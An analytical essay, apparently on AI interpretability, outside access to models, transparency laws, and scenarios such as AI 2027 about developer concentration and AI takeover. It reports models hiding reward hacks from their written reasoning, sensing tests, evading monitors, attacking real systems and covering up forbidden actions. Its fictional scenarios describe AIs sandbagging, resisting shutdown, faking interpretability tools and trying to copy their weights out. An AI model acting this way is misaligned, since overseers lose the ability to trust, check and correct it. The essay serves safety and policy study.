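Here b is a constant, each d is a direction called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. There may be a million features, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so perhaps fifty are active for any one word. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents.

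Researchers can also study a model's computations by tracing how its features affect one another. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active in the steps leading to the answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

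Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how early excitement about features faded. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to represent God might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. For practical tasks such as lie detection, feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

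The volume of data is another obstacle. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or other matters irrelevant to safety. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, a model said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95, when the correct answer is 88. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature represented wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging loses detail, however. A judge model picked the right turn from ten 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using the ordinary ones.

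Even an accurate probe makes a poor alarm if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's actions is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive actions and 1% of honest ones. In a million actions it would flag 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of the alarms would be genuine. A second model could check the alarms, but the developer would then have to trust that model.

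### Better news in 2026, and lower ambitions

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued that the field had misread the evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) had one main function. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is important but some of the reaction overexcited, partly because the 90% isn't comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%.

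Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what each neuron does wouldn't explain how the model reaches a decision, just as a list of every employee's job wouldn't show whether a company was committing fraud. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* takes his result seriously but says interpretability is still very far from solved. It quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, a founder of the field, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

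Two leading teams have given up on fully explaining a model in the near term. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, where his team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months, particularly catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't write about and finding its cause.

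The change reflects disappointment, but also demand for ways to investigate incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic has also built natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English descriptions. These descriptions can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it hasn't written that. A fluent description can still be wrong, so investigators need to check it against other evidence.

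### Why written reasoning can mislead

Reading a model's written reasoning is much easier than interpreting its activations. On hard problems a model often needs the text as working memory, so the text usually contains some of the steps that produced the answer, but it may omit others.

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned these hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often invented justifications for those answers.

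Counting how often models mention a hint may exaggerate how unfaithful their explanations are. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint were faithful by other measures. Still, someone reading those explanations for signs of improper influence wouldn't learn about the hint.

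Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

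Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, from 100 to 126:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that the problem had shrunk by a tenth when it had grown by a quarter. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product, but Google could compare it with a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

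Google says this is why it avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors. Accidental training is harder to avoid. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* documents how Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to training signals. Two separate technical errors affected Opus 4.6, and one of them went unnoticed for a long time. For Opus 4, the company seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid such exposure.

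Written reasoning can also mislead the AI models that developers use as monitors. In a simulation by UK AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, Exame reports. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations sound justified. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. But other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems.

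A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. In one test, the rate ranged from 57% to 83.7% across the models, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% during real use of Codex. These figures exclude any suspicions the models didn't write down.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google's model writes readable reasoning by default and can often evade a monitor when it has a motive, but that evading the monitor makes it worse at hard tasks. This is reassuring because the most dangerous tasks are probably hard. But written reasoning may not remain as useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

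Developers can also completely miss a model's ability to control its written reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet.

### Four levels of access

How much an outsider can learn depends on what the developer lets them see. For a closed frontier model, the usual arrangement looks like this:

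| Access | What it allows | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Asking questions and studying the answers, with safeguards on and often only a summary of the written reasoning | Any customer |
| Extended outside testing | Testing before release, with some safeguards off, and sometimes reading the full reasoning | Government institutes and a few chosen groups |
| Full weights | Recording and changing activations, training probes and autoencoders, retraining the model | The developer's staff |
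| Training data and records | Tracing a behaviour to its cause, checking what training rewarded, seeing what the model did inside the company | Some of the developer's staff, and occasionally an outside reviewer |

Developers set the conditions for extended testing. OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process the tested model's full written reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also worried that models from the same family may share blind spots, and the condition prevented it from checking the reasoning with another developer's models.

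A 2025 experiment gives some idea of how much access matters. For the study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that graded its answers, then challenged four teams to discover this hidden aim. The model had learned, for example, that the grader supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what.

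Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered its hidden aim. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only query the model, much as a customer would, and did not find it.

This result comes from one model, and only one team had restricted access. That team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell how much each helped. Anthropic later gave AI agents the same kind of auditing task, and those equipped with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more effectively than those without, even though they never saw the training data that had produced the fault. Access to the internals may therefore be enough in some cases. But all these auditors were looking for a fault that someone had planted, and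 a real one might be subtler or might not exist. Hidden loyalties could be even harder to find if whoever inserted them had also prepared the model for an audit.

### Open weights, and the computers to study them

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the third level of access. Cammarata's audit used a Chinese open-weight model, as did researchers in Anthropic's own fellowship programme when they tested averaged features. Anyone can repeat such work and dispute it. When Anthropic publishes a finding about Claude's internals, outsiders can check the argument but can't repeat the experiment.

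Much public interpretability research is therefore done on models that are months behind the frontier and often much smaller, so its findings may not carry over to frontier models. A method that detects test awareness in a small Qwen model could fail on a larger model that represents that awareness differently. Open-weight models also rarely come with their training data. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI do, but they are far from the frontier.

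Large open-weight models are expensive to study. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Just loading it takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and researchers would probably rent 16. At $2 per chip-hour, 16 chips cost about $23,000 a month, which a well-funded university group could afford.

Recording the activations is much more demanding. If the model has 60 layers and produces 7,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each word, the activations take up 840 kilobytes a word, or 840 terabytes for a billion words. Researchers can save space by sampling or by studying one layer, but they might miss a computation that spans several. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project Bau directs, is meant to help with this. It runs large open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers examine the internals remotely.

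### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM, which isn't a frontier developer, scored highest at 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The most capable developers therefore aren't necessarily the most transparent.

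The index measures what a company discloses rather than what it understands, so a company could score well and still know little about why its model behaves as it does. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for instance, gives Google a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out of it. That matters to a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of training data, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether Gemini is misaligned.

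Developers publish a lot about safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, and examines the risk of losing control of the model. The report is 217 pages long by thezvi's count. He praises its length but complains that he often couldn't tell what a score meant, and that Google compared Argon with different earlier models in different parts of the report so that Argon always came out ahead.

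Anthropic promises in its safety policy to produce a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the company will only "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review, and that it can change the policy at any time. Anthropic has nonetheless sought some outside review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR reviewed one of the company's risk reports, questioned the methodology and agreed that the risk was low. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic announced plans in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) for METR to review those incidents independently.

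### What the law requires, and internal deployment

Outsiders know least about internal deployment, because a model used only by a company's staff has no customers to report problems. Yet staff may give such a model access to the company's code and computers and run it with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use. OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use. Both companies took these steps voluntarily, although laws have begun to require some disclosure.

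| Law | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, publish a summary of training data |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
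| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

California's law explicitly covers internal deployment. A large developer's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries because they are exempt from the state's public-records law.

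The law also has a gap, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer. If he included everything that counts under the law, those models fall below the threshold, though the law still covers Anthropic if it has trained at least one larger model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which should cover many more models.

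The European Commission has broader powers to look inside models. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. It can demand access through a developer's interface or by other technical means, and ask for source code. These powers could give the Commission close to the access that Anthropic's successful auditing teams had, though it would need staff with the skills to use it.

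EU law is weaker on models that a company hasn't put on the market. It exempts research and testing before then, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies as early as that month. A ruling that the exemption applies would leave some models largely outside the law during their riskiest period.

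A published framework may contain little. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the compliance framework the company wrote alongside its own policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits as the first that a state has required of frontier developers. These audits could reveal more if they cover models that only staff use, because an auditor can ask for records that a developer would never publish.

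### Theft, misuse and cost

Developers have good reason to restrict access, because a trillion-parameter model fits on a hard drive and nobody can recall a stolen copy. But outside researchers can study a model without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit, and that developers could provide deeper access through controlled interfaces, secure rooms and legal agreements. Bau's project shows that remote study is practical, although its users work on models whose weights are already public. For a closed model, the developer would also have to limit how much data researchers can extract, because a large enough collection of activations could help a rival copy the model.

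Misuse is harder to rule out, since a researcher who can study a model with its safeguards off can also ask it for help with an attack. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google at first limited Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners for fear of such misuse, while voluntarily giving the American government early access. Vetting researchers and starting with older models would both reduce the danger. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so supervised access to a year-old closed model would expose few dangerous abilities that downloadable models lack. Outsiders could then study how Claude or GPT models work inside, but they wouldn't find a fault that first appeared in the newest one.

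Outside researchers would need chips that the developer could otherwise use for its own work, and help from its staff. The chips needn't be a large expense. One per cent of the budget for a $140 million training run would pay for about 700,000 chip-hours, enough to run a copy of a model on 16 chips for five years. The developer may find it harder to spare staff time, especially if the people who could explain the training records are also building the next model.

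Developers also want to protect their methods, and training records reveal more about those methods than weights do. Anthropic cut parts of METR's review of its research speed partly for this reason. One answer is to let a reviewer see everything and say publicly whether the omitted material would change the conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the reviewer, which is easier if the developer can't choose who does the review or end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

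## How concentration and limited interpretability shape futures together

Even an honest reviewer with full access can report only what current methods reveal about a model. Whether a missed flaw leads to disaster depends partly on how many other developers there are and what their models are like. A two-by-two grid helps separate these effects. One axis is the number of frontier developers, and the other is whether anyone can reliably work out what a model is trying to do, from its internals or its written reasoning. This section calls a model understandable if someone can and opaque if no one can, and today's models are closer to opaque.

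| | Opaque models | Understandable models |
|---|---|---|
| **Few developers** | A hidden flaw can affect everything that relies on the leading model. Few people outside the company could notice, but one order could stop it. | Accidents become rarer. The people in charge get AI that reliably obeys them, and outsiders have little to resist it with. |
| **Many developers** | At least one model is more likely to be flawed. Rivals may notice odd behaviour, but nobody can stop every developer. | Rivals and researchers can find one another's flaws. Criminals can also get models that do exactly what they ask. |

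When there are few developers and their models are opaque, early warnings reach mainly the developers' own staff. They might see a strange test result without being able to prove what it means, and their bosses would have to give up a lead over competitors to act on it. Having few developers does make a response easier to carry out once somebody decides on it. In June 2026, for example, a single letter from Washington took two Anthropic models off the market.

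AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a scenario in which models are opaque and developers face more competition. The leading American developer has two rivals only a month behind, and its misaligned model resists when the company tries to shut it down. A company that switches off its best model could drop from first place to third almost overnight, so it has a strong reason to explain the warning signs away.

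Opacity also makes it hard to know whether a safeguard will last. In Decentralised Mayhem, an ending by Özcan and colleagues, a fictional American company called OmniAI publishes the weights of a model with guardrails meant to survive malicious retraining. The guardrails hold at first, but by December 2027 a research collective has removed them without harming the model's performance. Hackers are soon using uncensored copies against retailers, logistics networks and local governments. OmniAI warns everyone but can't recall the weights it published.

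AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a forecast, aims for many developers and understandable models. Its Plan A is a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would take perhaps a decade to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan, says that AI models from other companies and countries would monitor each system and report anything suspicious to people. With less pressure to race, developers would have no reason to adopt forms of reasoning that people can't read.

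Misuse would still be a danger in the Government Office for Science's Open Frontier scenario. The Office expects outsiders to test open systems thoroughly and developers to get better at making them behave as intended. But attackers still remove the safeguards, and a model that does what its user wants can then help a malicious user cause harm.

### Few developers and understandable models

Concentration combined with good interpretability may be less safe than it first looks. Developers could find a model's unwanted aims and remove them before release, but the same methods would let whoever runs the company confirm that the model will carry out their orders, including orders that most people would refuse.

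Someone who wants to use AI to seize power has a reason to hesitate if they can't be sure the AI is loyal to them. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a few of the executives and officials in charge of the best AI fantasise about taking over the world. Some hold back because they worry that their allies, or the AI itself, might betray them.

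An invented example shows how better methods could remove that worry. A plotter values success at 1 and failure, which means prison, at −3. If the AI obeys with probability q, and the plot succeeds whenever it does, the plot is worth

q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

This is positive only if q is above 75%. Someone who thinks the AI has a 60% chance of obeying won't attempt a coup. If interpretability research raises that to 95%, the same person might. The research has made accidents less likely, but it has also made a coup more likely, even though no one's character has changed.

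Understanding a model's reasoning can also protect against abuse if enough people share that understanding, which helps to deter the plotters in *AI 2027*. The company has already replaced its unreadable model with one that reasons in plain English, so anyone checking that reasoning for signs of misalignment would probably also notice a secret loyalty to one executive. A plotter would need to control who reads it. But reading the reasoning would not stop a leader who openly gives a bad order to a model built to obey that leader. Only people with the authority to refuse or overrule the order could stop it.

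### When only the developer can understand the model

If interpretability methods improve but most outsiders still get only a customer's access, a model could easily be understandable to its developer and opaque to everyone else. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, that level of access wasn't enough to find the model's hidden aim.

A developer that alone understands its models could remove accidental flaws, but it could also insert a hidden loyalty, and outsiders would have no good way to tell its model from an honest company's. Honest companies would suffer too, because they couldn't prove that they deserved trust. The risk of abuse of power is probably higher than in a world where nobody understands the models, because the developer can rely on its AI and nobody else can check it.

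In the *AI 2027* scenario, American diplomats tell China that its leading model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and say they can prove it if they may examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They run American-designed tests in their own data centres instead, and the tests wrongly clear DeepCent-2, which by then may effectively control security there. The Americans have good methods but can't apply them to the weights, because the Chinese have no reason to trust those methods.

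### One flawed system, or all of them

How many developers would be safest if each might have a flawed model? The following numbers are purely illustrative. Each developer has a 20% chance of building a system with a serious hidden flaw, and its checks catch half of such flaws. That leaves a 10% chance that its system is flawed. If p is this remaining chance and n is the number of independent developers, then

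chance that at least one system is flawed = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance that every system is flawed = pⁿ

| Developers | Checks catch | At least one system flawed | Every system flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Five, independent | 50% | 41% | 0.001% |
| One | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Five, independent | 90% | 9.6% | About 1 in 300 million |
| Five, sharing one flawed method | 50% | 10% | 10% |

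In the last row, the five developers use the same training method and the same checks, so their systems are either all sound or all flawed. Even a 10% chance that the developers are linked in this way raises the chance that every system is flawed from 0.001% to about 1%. Real developers do share staff, published research and many of the same mistakes.

Whether one developer is safer than five depends on how many flawed systems it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose each developer's system independently has a 10% chance of being flawed. If one flawed system is enough, the risk of disaster is 10% with one developer and 41% with five. If sound systems can contain flawed ones, so that disaster requires every system to be flawed, five developers are far safer than one. If disaster requires at least two flawed systems out of five, the risk is 8.1%, slightly lower than the 10% risk with a single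 developer.

Having several developers probably protects against some dangers better than others. Other companies' models might detect a cyberattack and help repair the damage, but they might be unable to contain an engineered virus once someone has released it. A planner worried mainly about pandemics therefore has more reason to want few developers than a planner worried mainly about hacking.

Better checks narrow the difference. Five developers whose checks catch 90% of flaws have about the same chance of at least one flawed system as a single developer whose checks catch half. But the table assumes that five developers take as much care as one, whereas in most of the race models they take less. If competition reduced the share of flaws caught from a half to a quarter, the chance of at least one flawed system among five would be 56%, and the chance that all five were flawed would still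 be under 0.01%.

### Two concentrated futures with different security scores

The Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios are both highly concentrated, with two leading companies in the first and a single partnership in the second. Yet the Government Office for Science gives Transformation Economy 4 out of 5 for security and Take-Off only 1.

In Transformation Economy, developers can verify their systems' reasoning to some extent. The systems are harder to manipulate than earlier ones, and companies usually take suitable precautions when they deploy them. In Take-Off, the leading system acquired unintended goals during training, and people can't verify its reasoning. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy its weights to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work.

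The systems in the two scenarios differ in capability as well as opacity. Those in Transformation Economy can do most of what a remote worker does and typically need a person to set the direction. Those in Take-Off outperform experts at nearly everything and coordinate with one another too fast for direct human oversight. A method that works on Transformation Economy's systems could easily fail on Take-Off's.

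Both scenarios also score 1 for global cooperation, but for different reasons. In Transformation Economy, other countries depend on American technology and have to consider what Washington wants in order to keep it. In Take-Off, there is an arms race, and officials dismiss warnings about the leading system and put it in charge of critical infrastructure. They might have ignored the system's reasoning too if they had been able to read it, although evidence of a plan to escape would have been harder to dismiss than a leaked memo.

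We can't tell from the office's scores how much interpretability matters by itself. They do suggest a plausible sequence of events in which AI takes over AI research, the resulting systems become too complicated to check, and people hand over control before they find the flaw. Verification would give people a chance to interrupt this sequence, if they were willing to stop when verification failed.

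Transformation Economy may be only a stage on the way to Take-Off. The office warns that after 2030 fully automated research could suddenly produce systems whose reasoning people struggle to follow. Transformation Economy's score of 4 also reflects developers' success with their own models more than safety in general, since open-weight models still help attackers. Augmented Growth, which has equally capable AI but less concentration, scores 5 because defensive AI stops most large attacks and allied countries have agreed on safety standards.

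### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* comes closer to a controlled comparison, because its two endings begin with the same companies, models and evidence. In September 2027 a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 doing AI research, each running at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 no longer reasons in English, and the older model that monitors it can't interpret its internal language.

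There are warning signs about Agent-4, but they are circumstantial. Adding random noise to the model improves its work on some safety research, as though it had been performing badly on purpose. Interpretability probes suggest that it is processing ideas about deception and AI takeover when its tasks don't involve them. The safety team wants to switch it off, but the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the New York Times, the government and the company set up a joint committee to decide whether to shut Agent-4 down.

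In the Race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 then builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results whenever people test it but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee members think they can see inside Agent-5, so they trust it with more. In 2030 a later AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

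In the Slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. It cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which makes the safety team about five times as large. They question isolated copies from different weeks about their earlier research, and the copies contradict one another. This gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

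OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans. OpenBrain tries out training methods and reads the results, and in January 2028 it produces a model that is both readable and aligned.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The committee, increasingly on Agent-5's advice | The committee, after a merger that adds rival companies' leaders |
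| What they can see | Reassuring results from tools that the AI has corrupted | The model's reasoning in English, at least until more capable successors arrive |
| Who else can see it | Nobody independent | Dozens of outside researchers who have joined the project |
| Main danger | Misaligned AI | A small group with reliable AI |

If two committee members changed their minds, the vote in one ending would become the vote in the other. Public pressure and fear of misalignment persuade the majority to slow down, but the public is just as angry before the vote in the Race ending. What people can see differs between the endings mostly after the decision, because researchers can't investigate properly until the committee accepts a delay.

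Development also becomes more concentrated in the Slowdown ending. To protect America's lead, the President has five trailing American companies shut down their projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Between ten and twenty executives and officials control the project. They must all approve changes to the model's aims, and each can read the records of how the others have used the model, which makes secret plotting difficult.

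But voters can't read those records, and they don't learn that the public version has instructions to improve public opinion of AI. Both main parties get equal help from the AI in the 2028 election, partly because some committee members have principles and partly because someone might blow the whistle. A future with few developers and understandable models could look like this, with people surviving but depending on the restraint of a committee they can't remove. An interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the scenario's two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

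The endings also differ in whether one AI system is flawed or all of them are. In the Race ending, both the American and Chinese AIs are misaligned, and they make a deal at humanity's expense. In the Slowdown ending, only the Chinese AI is misaligned, and the American AI is strong enough to bargain on behalf of the people it serves. One aligned system is enough in this story, but only because it has more computing power than the misaligned one.

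### Criticisms and revisions

Much of the argument about *AI 2027* concerns its speed. Patel (2026) interviewed two AI researchers in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Those who think organisations adopt new technology slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would also doubt that AI could transform armies and factories within a year.

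The original forecast relied heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length would mean that AI could replace programmers, and people disagree about whether each doubling should come faster than the last. The assumption about doublings has a large effect. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 5 / 0.1 = 50 months. A forecast that assumes this will predict a dramatic change within about four years, almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

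Another objection is that the plot gives one American company a clear lead. Actual leads have been short, so the AI Futures Project wrote its later scenario with three close competitors. That scenario also drops the Slowdown ending's convenient assumption that a highly capable, misaligned AI would let people shut it down. I also doubt that researchers could go from an unreadable, hostile model to a readable, aligned one in about three months, as they do in that ending.

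The revisions have gone in both directions. *AI 2027* includes a note that 2027 was its authors' most likely year when they published it, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028; events are running at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
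| August 2026 | The estimated pace rises to between 70% and 90% |
| November 2026 | The forecasters all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The first row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), which relied on METR's review of Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times, a level the scenario reached five months later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors. The new date also depends on METR's 80% figure, which was very tentative.

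Kokotajlo and his co-authors also graded the scenario's other predictions in August. They had expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and it apparently hadn't. Leading American companies had worse security than predicted, and a survey showed no rise in public concern about AI. The merger prediction matters most for concentration, because the plot depends on a single Chinese developer having nearly all of the country's computing power.

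None of these revisions tests the part of the story about interpretability. Faster progress would leave less time to investigate a warning, but it wouldn't show whether a committee would heed one.

### A lead that rivals can't see

Opacity can hide capability as well as misalignment. A developer may keep its best model secret and may not itself know everything the model can do. Rivals then have to guess how far behind they are.

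Not knowing how capable anyone's AI is could calm a race. A government that thinks it is level with its rival has no reason to take desperate measures, and in the 2013 race model, teams take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies report on Agent-4 before OpenBrain finishes it. Beijing learns that it is two months behind, and some officials urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. Those officials might have waited if they had known less about OpenBrain's progress.

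A government that knows its rivals can hide a lead may assume the worst. The leader might be only two months ahead, while its rival would attack its data centres if it saw more than a 10% chance of a lead longer than a year. Inspectors who could confirm the two-month lead would prevent the attack. Without them, a few rumours might be enough to cause it. Similarly, the leader can't prove that it has stopped development. In December 2027 of the scenario, the United States and China fail to agree on a slowdown, partly because neither trusts the available checks to stop the other from cheating.

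The calming effect is probably weak by now. Developers have announced models they were withholding, so rivals know that public rankings can understate a lead. A common measure of progress might help. *AI #197* notes that OpenAI offered its pretraining losses partly as such a measure, to help pace the frontier. This kind of number can reveal a lead without revealing how to copy it, if outsiders can check it.

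Plan A tries to limit hidden leads by tracking chips. The two governments would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the governments could locate 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Each government would then know roughly how far ahead the other could be, even without understanding the other's models perfectly.

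That estimate depends on how much computing power dangerous AI needs. In a LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, one reader objected that open publication might lead someone to a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough, and wanted governments to restrict research knowledge to people with security clearance. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could secretly run it and break the agreement. Secrecy could slow some developers, but it may also persuade excluded countries to invest more in their own research.

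### Five policies in four worlds

A policy that works in one cell of the grid may fail in another. A joint project would reduce the number of developers and open weights would increase it, so these two policies also partly determine which cell the world is in. Özcan and colleagues accept that open weights can limit the concentration of power, but recommend relying on them only alongside strong defences against misuse.

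Shared access, in the form Forethought recommends, lets several trusted parties use the best models without necessarily letting any of them inspect the models' internals. Outside audits with internal access let auditors inspect the internals, but don't necessarily let more parties use the models. According to *AI #197*, OpenAI has agreed to some form of evaluators based inside the company, but what they could find would depend on what OpenAI lets them examine.

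Disclosure of internal models could range from announcing that a model exists to publishing everything about it. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for nearly full disclosure, in which everyone could see whatever any one AI researcher can see, such as training code, and could run the same experiments. This would make it much easier to write and enforce safety rules. It would also give every trailing developer the leader's methods, which would reassure someone worried about coups but alarm someone worried about engineered viruses.

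The entries below are judgements based on the arguments and scenarios above, and they assume that developers comply.

| Policy | Few developers, opaque models | Few developers, understandable models | Many developers, opaque models | Many developers, understandable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One joint project** | Helps if the project uses its lead to slow down; leaves no independent system for comparison | Reduces accidents further but creates the greatest risk of abuse, so several people need a veto | Lowers the chance that any system is flawed and raises the chance that all are | Gives up rivals who can check one another; worthwhile mainly if misuse is the chief danger |
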